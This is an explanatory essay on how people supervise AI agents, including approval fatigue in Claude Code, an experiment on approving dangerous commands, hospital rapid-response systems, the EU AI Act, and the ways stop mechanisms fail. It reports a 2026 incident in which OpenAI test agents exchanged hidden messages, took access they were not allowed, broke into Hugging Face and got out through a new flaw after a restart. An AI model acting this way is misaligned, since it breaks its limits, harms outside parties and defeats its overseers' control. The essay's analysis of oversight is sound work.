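A developer can approve each of an agent's actions before it happens, or let the agent run and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how Claude Code users combine the two. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the main figures. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

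Anthropic believes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they can reject a bad one before it runs and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may have mostly stopped checking, since they gave up a great many approvals and still left more than 90% of turns alone. They interrupted a larger share of turns than beginners did, but this may only be because their turns were longer. If their turns lasted 1.8 times as long and both groups interrupted equally often per minute, the rate per turn would rise from 5% to 9% even though nobody was watching more closely.

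Anthropic's explanation is still plausible. Refusing an action at a prompt does not count as an interruption, so the 5% leaves out some of what beginners do to control the agent. Auto-approval may also have risen for reasons that have little to do with trust or neglect. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. People whose agents kept failing may also have given up long before their 750th session.

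More importantly, the figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Such interruptions can be sensible without preventing any harm. To measure skill, someone would also have to grade the turns that people did not interrupt, because those include the ones they should have interrupted.

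Human oversight was also less common on complex tasks. Among developers using Anthropic's models through its API, some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. This doesn't prove neglect, because developers may use other safeguards for complex tasks. But an agent has more chances to make a mistake its supervisor won't see when a task is longer and more complicated.

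### Approving a dangerous command

Asking people to approve every action seems to be safer only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving requests without much attention "approval fatigue".

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people approve a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

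The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the check blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so people were a poor backup in this setting.

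Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and the prevalence effect probably contributed, since nearly everything testers had seen by then was harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

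Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that the automated check would become the default for many of its customers a week later. It also gave no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check, so the comparison is incomplete.

The setting was artificial too. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so they had much less reason to read the request than a developer who could lose a week's work or a customer's data. Someone paid to finish a coding exercise there might even assume, correctly, that nothing could do much damage. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, while real requests may be harder to judge.

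Anthropic's data from real use support the experiment's result but are not conclusive. Its staff had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which arrangement to work under, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

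People can be critical of an agent in some circumstances: users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. The 3% rate isn't enough by itself to show that users are careless. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor who rejected every dangerous request and no others would reject 0.1% of them. People also often reject a plan because they want something different, which has little to do with danger.

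Still, the 3% can serve as a rough false-alarm rate for the experiment. If testers refused ordinary requests about as often as real users do, they were 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. After 50 requests, the ratio falls to less than 2, so a refusal would be weak evidence that the command was dangerous. This estimate is crude because it combines two different groups of people, but it suggests that the testers' choices were slightly better than random early on and closer to random later.

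Many developers no longer see most permission requests. By June 2026, half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program could do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves. This is reasonable despite the 13.6% figure, because an engineer who knows the system and sees one request a day is in a very different position from a tester reviewing their fiftieth request. The experiment does not show how well that engineer would do.

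### When overruling the machine helps

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better than the testers. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a worker decides whether the case needs an investigation. The worker sees a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with one of the highest scores.

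A technical fault temporarily gave the software some wrong inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers had spoken to the caller and could read the family's history, so they could notice a score that made no sense. They also had to decide on each report, whereas the testers only had to let the agent continue. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but nobody has tested them side by side. The study's standard for judging the workers was the corrected score, which is still only an estimate of risk, so the result does not show that every override was right for the child.

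Other studies have found that people make results worse when they overrule a machine. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that had begun using a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers hired against the test's recommendations, the worse their hires were on average, judged by how long they stayed in the job. On the whole, the managers were mistaken or biased, though they may have thought they could see something the test had missed.

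Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial show a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and some evidence suggests they made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have.

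These results are compatible with the Allegheny County result. The hotline's software was malfunctioning in the cases that mattered, so a worker who disagreed with it had a good chance of being right. The hiring test and the bail algorithm were working normally, so an override had to beat their usual accuracy to be an improvement. A supervisor may therefore be good at recognising a breakdown and still do harm by overruling a working system whenever they disagree with it.

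Accuracy is also only part of what matters when deciding whether to stop. The stop threshold gives more weight to a missed disaster than to a needless halt, but these studies do not.

### From the first alert to the halt at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline shows how long it can take a well-equipped organisation to notice a problem, stop it and find out who is responsible. Most of the timeline comes from a technical report that OpenAI published the following month.

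| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages in an unexpected way, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and paused a number of tests. |
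| 7 July | OpenAI allowed the tests to restart after repairs. |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face took place. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, told Hugging Face, and blocked the test from running again. |
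| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. |

OpenAI began to stop the tests 22 days after the alert of 27 June. By then the break-in was over and Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it apparently thought it might be a victim itself, which would not have prompted it to look for the attacker among its own agents.

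The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight. OpenAI itself says some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. But the test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, so suspicious network activity had an obvious innocent explanation, and the alert may have seemed weak evidence that anything was wrong. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff had dealt with that month.

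Pausing the internal test would probably only have delayed some research, while letting it continue risked harm to people outside the company. Given that difference, even a weak sign could have justified a pause while someone investigated. But the staff on call may not have known how far the harm could spread, and so may have thought a pause would prevent little.

Responders did better on 19 July. They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face. Finding that connection took until the next day, so waiting for it would have left the agents running longer. But five and a half hours is still a long time with software this fast, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems during it.

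The events of 5 to 7 July are more worrying than a slow reaction, because OpenAI had by then stopped some of its tests. Its staff found and fixed a real security flaw, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Responders had already come across those messages on 27 June, and another team had seen them in May. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and early the next day agents were on the public internet again.

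Outsiders cannot easily tell why OpenAI allowed the restart. METR, which evaluates AI systems, confirms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI approved it on 7 July. But METR's review covered only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's own investigation, so the only account of what the staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

Restarting a system safely takes a fuller diagnosis than stopping it. OpenAI fixed the flaw its responders had found, and the agents then got out through a different one.

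## Building expert judgement into operator workflows

During a test, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether an alert was serious enough to stop the test. An organisation can make part of such a decision beforehand, when nobody is under pressure. It can also make it easier for people to act on what they notice later.

Suppose a company has an AI agent move 50,000 customer records to a new database overnight, in 50 batches of 1,000, while one engineer supervises.

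### Before the run

The engineer starts by listing the events expected in a successful run. The naval commander in the Gulf War doubted the missile report because he knew which messages he should have been hearing. A written list gives a less experienced supervisor some of that knowledge. Next to each expected event, the engineer notes what would count as a departure and what should happen then.

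| Expected | Departure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A backup finishes before the first batch | No confirmation by 10 p.m. | The run does not start |
| A batch finishes about every four minutes | No finished batch for 12 minutes | The engineer reads the log |
| As many records arrive as leave | The counts differ | The system pauses after the current batch |
| The agent writes only to the new database | It tries to write anywhere else | The system blocks the action and tells the engineer |
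| The old records stay in place until morning | The agent asks to delete them | A person decides |

The backup and the slow batch are on the list because an ordinary alarm responds to events and may not go off when an expected event fails to happen. A slow batch usually has a harmless cause, so checking the log is enough. Mismatched counts should almost never occur in a sound run, and pausing between batches delays the work by a few minutes, so the system can pause without asking anyone when the counts don't match.

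Premortems and earlier failures can suggest more triggers for stopping a run. But people will ignore a trigger that keeps halting sound runs, much as many airline pilots thought the rules for abandoning a landing were unrealistic and landed anyway. The engineer can test each trigger on the logs of earlier runs. A result of no halts in 40 sound runs is encouraging, but a trigger that falsely halts 7% of sound runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test.

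The team should also agree on who may loosen a trigger once the run has started. At 1 a.m., with five batches left, a tired supervisor can easily decide that the 12-minute limit was too strict.

### Dividing the work between checks, limits and people

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so having a person approve everything makes little sense. Automatic checks suit questions that a program can answer, such as whether two counts match. They should get their data from a source other than the agent, because an agent that has miscounted will report the wrong count.

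Preset limits are suited to preventing harm that is too fast or too large to leave to anyone's reactions. If the agent has no permission to write to other databases, it can't damage them even if the engineer is asleep. Mitchell and colleagues call such limits "bounded autonomy" and recommend them partly to save people's attention for decisions that need it.

People should decide matters that depend on what the company wants or on facts the system doesn't have. A program can confirm that the old records have been copied, but it may lack the information that the finance department still needs them for an audit. Human judgement is also useful for reviewing plans, and users of Claude Code already reject far more plans than individual actions.

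For the remaining work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit and then shows all its changes together. This is easier to judge than a stream of separate commands, but it is safe only for reversible changes. They also advise against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the output is approved. A developer with a deadline is in that position. Small teams can't spare a second person for every run, but they can probably find one for the few irreversible steps.

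### What the supervisor sees during the run

Suppose four batches in a row take four, five, seven and nine minutes, all within the limit. An operator can't see that the times are rising on a screen that shows only the latest figure, but a simple graph would show it. The screen should also list expected events that have not happened yet and show the time left before the next irreversible step.

It is harder to show whether the agent's work is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots.

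In the opening study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common cause, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The estimate was in the log, but participants found the log long and repetitive, and several concentrated on the final result.

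The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page.

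For the last study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links to the evidence. Every participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the plain log for four and the new interface for the other four. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Plain log | New interface |
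|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, people caught exactly as many wrong answers as before. They seemed to catch them faster, though the sample is too small to be sure. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

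The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand and ticked items according to the agent's log, even when the log was wrong. The ticks therefore repeated the agent's account in a more convincing form. A safer design would use ticks only for facts that something other than the agent has confirmed, and mark the rest as the agent's claims.

Parts of the interface are still worth copying. Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, such as that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay less. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A supervisor can ask any agent to list its assumptions and what it couldn't find, although an agent can't report assumptions it hasn't identified.

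### Supervising without redoing the work

A good display is of limited use to someone who tries to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops with four groups of three people who had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the format of the answers had made them fall back into old grading habits.

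The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Two of the four left out an accept-or-reject button for each test so that people wouldn't go back to checking every test. One separated finding errors from fixing them. All four sorted or grouped the tests so that the overseer could start with the important ones, such as unusual answers or students who had narrowly failed.

The workshops did not measure whether these designs help people catch more errors. Some groups wanted to see the AI's confidence scores and review the lowest-scoring cases first, which would miss mistakes in cases with high scores. Also checking a few cases at random would give the overseer some chance of finding those mistakes.

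Feelings can also influence which errors people look for. One participant looked for answers the AI had marked too generously, since that seemed most efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another thought generous marking did no harm and looked for students whom the AI had marked too strictly. An organisation that cares equally about both kinds of error has to tell its supervisors so, or each will decide for themselves which to look for.

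### "Look here" or "do this"

An alert can point to a problem ("the last ten batches were slow") or recommend an action ("restart the database"). Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), using a simulator in which 27 pilots dealt with ice building up on their aircraft. Some had a display that showed where the ice was, and others had one that showed what to do about it.

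Both displays helped pilots when accurate, but pilots did worse with an inaccurate display than with none, especially if it gave commands. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that displays of the situation are preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Onnasch and colleagues likewise found that people cope worse with a failure when the automation has been choosing actions for them.

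A supervisor who is given a recommendation doesn't have to work out what is going on, so they have less chance to notice when the recommendation doesn't fit the situation. But there isn't always time to work it out. Collision-avoidance systems in airliners tell pilots to climb or descend, because a crew that stopped to interpret the traffic might hit the other aircraft.

For most work with agents, an alert should probably show what is odd and where to look. It can also recommend an action if delay would be harmful and its recommendations have a good record. Even an alert that only shows where to look has a weakness, because people may assume that everything else is fine.

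### Acting on a doubt without proof

At batch 31, the counts match and the timing is normal, but the engineer thinks some phone numbers in the new database look short. They can't say what is wrong. In many workplaces, they would need a stronger case before anyone agreed to stop.

Hospitals have tried to remove this obstacle with rapid response teams, which come to a ward when a patient may be deteriorating. Staff can call the team because of an abnormal pulse or blood pressure, and in many hospitals they can also call it simply because they are seriously worried.

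The largest early trial of medical emergency teams found no clear benefit. In MERIT, published as *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), Hillman, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team or carry on as before. Staff in hospitals with a team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.86 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

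The teams may still have been useful despite this result. Staff often failed to call even when a patient met the criteria, the hospitals had only a few months to get used to the system, and results improved in the comparison hospitals too. In *Rapid response systems* (2015), Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon combined 29 studies and found about 13% fewer hospital deaths and 35% fewer cardiac arrests among adults. Most of those studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so other improvements in care may explain some of the gain. Other workplaces can learn from MERIT that people who have permission to call for help don't always do so.

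In England, Martha's Rule also gives patients and their families the right to call for an urgent review. Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after hospital staff failed to act on her parents' concerns, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under the rule, staff must ask patients and families at least daily how the patient is doing. Staff who think their colleagues are not taking appropriate action can also ask a different team for a review, as NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule in first 16 months* (2026) explains.

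The most recent national totals cover September 2024 to February 2026. They come from Luck's *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* (2026) and NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026).

| | Number |
|---|---|
| All calls | 12,301 |
| Calls about a patient who was acutely deteriorating | 4,047 (33%) |
| Of those, calls that led to a change in treatment | 1,786 |
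| Of those, calls that led to an intervention described as life-saving | 534 |
| Calls made by staff | 1,781 |
| Staff calls that helped identify acute deterioration | 1,080 (61%) |

Calls from people other than staff identified deterioration about 28% of the time. Many of the rest were still useful, since almost 3,000 calls exposed problems such as delayed medication. The total has not overwhelmed the system, at roughly one call a week for each of the 143 hospital sites in the original pilot, and fewer if the sites that joined later are included.

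The 534 interventions include transfers to specialist wards, and some of those patients would have been transferred anyway, perhaps a few hours later. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many lives the interventions saved. The 1,781 staff calls may be the most relevant figure for other industries, because trained professionals evidently needed a way to bypass their own colleagues. In September, NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026) announced that emergency departments would have the rule by March 2028.

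Another approach is to detect worry that staff haven't voiced. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on them more often and add more comments to the chart. A system called CONCERN looks for these patterns and shows staff a risk level for each patient. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports a year-long trial covering more than 60,000 hospital stays in 74 units, half of which used CONCERN. In those units, patients' risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower than in the others, and their stays were about 11% shorter. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common, possibly because staff recognised sick patients sooner.

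This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but staff knew which units had the system, and an effect this large needs confirmation elsewhere. CONCERN also depends on nurses noticing things and having time to record them. If hospitals automated charting, the patterns CONCERN relies on could disappear. A similar tool for agents might detect when a developer keeps reopening the same file, but nobody seems to have tested one.

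The engineer's equivalent of a rapid response team is a colleague who has agreed beforehand to answer that night. The engineer pauses the run between batches and calls. The colleague compares a few records and finds an error that would not have shown up in any count. The agent has converted phone numbers from text to numbers, which removes any leading zeros.

### Giving reasons before approving

Mitchell and colleagues want supervisors to think before approving an important step. Their proposals include having supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and adding a question to the approval screen, such as what evidence would change the supervisor's mind. They argue for these measures in their paper but do not test them.

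The best related evidence comes from a different kind of task, choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people did this with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked using the AI this way less. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

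A written reason can also be worthless. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to explain each judgement, and many who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that the steps seemed logical. They gave their reasons after deciding, so this is not direct evidence against asking for reasons beforehand, but it shows how easily people can justify a mistake. Someone who has to type a reason 50 times a night will also soon paste in the same sentence each time.

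It would be better to ask for a prediction that can be proved wrong. Before approving the deletion of the old records, the engineer could write "this will remove 50,000 rows from one table and nothing else", and a trial run could show whether that is true. At 20 seconds each, predictions would take 100 minutes for 300 actions, but only one minute for three irreversible steps, which is a reasonable amount of time.

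### Who may stop the system

People may not stop a machine even when they have a clear right to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. An employee stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

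One remedy is to make a specific person responsible for stopping the run. The engineer on duty should be able to halt it without permission, and everyone else involved should know whom to tell. Restarting should be harder, and ideally require the agreement of someone who was not trying to finish the job that night.

People also need protection when they halt a system and nothing turns out to be wrong. When the threshold for stopping is low, most justified halts turn out to have been unnecessary, so a manager who judges supervisors by the outcome will teach them to wait. It is fairer to judge whether the halt was reasonable given what the person knew. Many airlines have a no-fault policy for crews who abandon a landing, but crews still do so at a low rate, which shows that the policy is not enough by itself. Protection needn't cover malice or recklessness. A person who halts sound runs every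 week may need better information or training.

The law gives little protection to operators who stop automation over a weak signal. Perez notes that California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These laws would not cover an engineer who paused a database transfer because some phone numbers looked odd.

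Authority to stop an agent is also of little use if the stop doesn't reach the whole system. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent, and different firms usually control them.

| Where the stop acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Other systems may still carry out instructions it has already given |
| The agent's access to tools | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
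| The server running the agent's program | Someone or something can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The program keeps running, with its earlier requests still in progress |
| The processors | Existing controls cover who may acquire chips and do not stop them running |
| The power supply | The logs may be damaged, and effects elsewhere remain |

None of these recalls a message or payment that the agent has already sent. The July incident at OpenAI revealed another place, the shared software store through which the agents exchanged messages. Before a run, a supervisor should know which of these places they can reach and whom to call about the others.

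Some stops affect more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Stop commands also need authentication, because an attacker could otherwise use them to shut the system down.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate:

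- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system, which it calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 26(5), deployers must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, even when they are following the instructions for use.

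These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that moves customer records would probably not count as high-risk.

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven, including the AI Act. The Act goes further than most, but Perez identifies several gaps in it:

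- **The safe state.** The Act does not define one or say how to reach it. A halted agent may have left work half finished in systems that belong to other firms.
- **The trigger.** The deployer decides whether there is reason to suspend use, and has to rely largely on instructions written by the provider. The Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding risks.
- **Coordination.** The Act sets out who must notify whom, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to 15 days, while agents act within seconds.
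- **Public authority.** Regulators can take a system off the market or have it disabled, but they have no power to use the stop function that Article 14 requires.
- **Restarting.** The Act does not say who may approve a return to service or on what evidence.

Some of these criticisms would be hard for a general law to address. A safe state for a hiring tool has little in common with one for a power grid, so technical standards or industry-specific rules are a better place to define it. The requirement to give overseers authority also partly settles who may stop a system, at least within the deployer's organisation. The lack of any rule for confirming a stop or approving a restart is harder to defend, because those problems arise with nearly every system.

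Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, mostly using two language models to classify them. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them (80%). In 340 of those, a way to stop it was available but no one used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

For systems that act with little supervision, the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in five. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about agents like the one moving the records. The larger result depends heavily on classing harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The database also consists of things that went wrong, and successful stops are less likely to be reported, so the 80% doesn't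 measure how often people fail to stop faulty AI.

### After the run

By morning the team has corrected the phone numbers, which was easy because the old records were still there. The engineer records what looked odd and when, how worried they were, what they did and what the cause turned out to be. They should record the same details when a concern comes to nothing, or the record will contain only successes, like interviews about memorable incidents.

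Over time, such a record can supply figures supervisors usually lack. Suppose that after a year the team finds shortened text in 6 of 10 faulty runs and 12 of 400 sound ones. The sign then has a likelihood ratio of 20. Ten faulty runs are too few for a precise estimate, but this is much better than a guess. For a fair count, the team also has to check for the sign in a sample of runs that worried nobody, and include faults discovered later.

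People who raise concerns need to hear what happened as a result. An early evaluation of Martha's Rule found that hospitals should do more to tell patients what action followed their call. Without this feedback, callers can't learn which of their worries were justified, and may stop calling.

Managers could misuse the record, for example by ranking engineers by the number of needless halts. Mitchell and colleagues give a similar warning about software that monitors how carefully people review an agent's work, because employers could use it to judge performance. If managers use the record this way, people will stop writing down their doubts. It is safer to use the entries to improve the run. A new line in the list for the next transfer has the system compare a random sample of records from each batch, character by character, with the originals.

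## Training and testing supervisors

The next person to supervise a transfer will have the longer list but may still not notice that a phone number looks odd. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to explain it. To teach it, a trainer has to find out what the expert noticed and give others practice at noticing it. The organisation then needs to test whether they can.

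### Finding out what an expert noticed

Experts often say that their judgement comes from experience and leave it at that. They can say much more about a particular incident, so the critical decision method starts with one. Klein and his colleagues developed this type of interview in their studies of fire commanders. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, advise choosing an incident that someone less experienced might have failed to handle. The interviewer then goes through it several times:

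1. The expert tells the story from beginning to end, with few interruptions.
2. The two of them draw up a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment. The interviewer marks the decision points, where someone could have acted differently, and any moment when the expert's view of the situation changed.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, what they expected, what they wanted to achieve and whether it reminded them of an earlier case.
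4. The interviewer asks what-if questions, which change a detail of the story or leave out something the expert did.

The firefighting interviews showed that one officer had judged the heat of a fire by the colour of its smoke, and that another had moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard crashing into the street after its supports burned away. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* (Islam, Weir and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a what-if question: how would the doctor have responded if the patient had caught a different pathogen? A doctor who would have done the same was probably relying on something other than the pathogen, even if they had talked about it a lot.

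The engineer who stopped the record transfer could similarly be asked whether they would have noticed the problem if every phone number had been short. If the short numbers stood out only because others were longer, a trainee who learns to look for numbers that differ from the rest will miss a column in which every number is wrong in the same way.

The method depends on memory, so Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the previous three months, although they think people remember dramatic ones well for a year or more. They also describe their analysis of decision points as largely inferential, so the cues it identifies still need checking.

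### What neonatal nurses knew

In *Critical Decision Method*, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed experienced neonatal nurses, who could often tell that a premature baby was developing sepsis but attributed this to intuition. When the nurses described particular babies, they mentioned dozens of concrete signs. More than a third of these were missing from the medical and training literature of the time.

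Some signs of infection in premature babies are the opposite of those in adults. Klein recounts in *Sources of Power* (1998) that adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, while premature babies become less so. If a baby has cried every time a nurse lifted it onto the scales and one day does not, an experienced nurse worries, but a trainee might well take the calm as a good sign.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) applied the method to necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills many of the premature babies who get it. She interviewed 14 nurses their managers considered experts and five with less experience. Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late. They also concentrated on the bowel, with little about the rest of the baby.

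The early signs are hard to use because most babies in intensive care show some of them at some point, and a nurse can explain away nearly any sign that occurs alone. Militello found that the nurses looked for combinations of signs.

| What the nurse finds | What the nurse usually does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing belly | Looks for further bowel signs and for signs of infection |
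| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity | Tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that they can stop feeds and examine the baby |
| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen | Calls a doctor immediately |

A new nurse can learn this table in a few minutes, though recognising the change in colour will take longer.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies, but with only five less experienced nurses, she could also have missed a difference. Her interviews covered hunches that proved wrong and cases the nurses had missed, so they are more balanced than a collection of successes. They describe how nurses reason but don't measure how often that reasoning is right.

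### Practising against a panel of experts

ShadowBox is a way to train people in expert judgement when no expert is available to teach them. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the original version. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note which of the experts' considerations they had missed.

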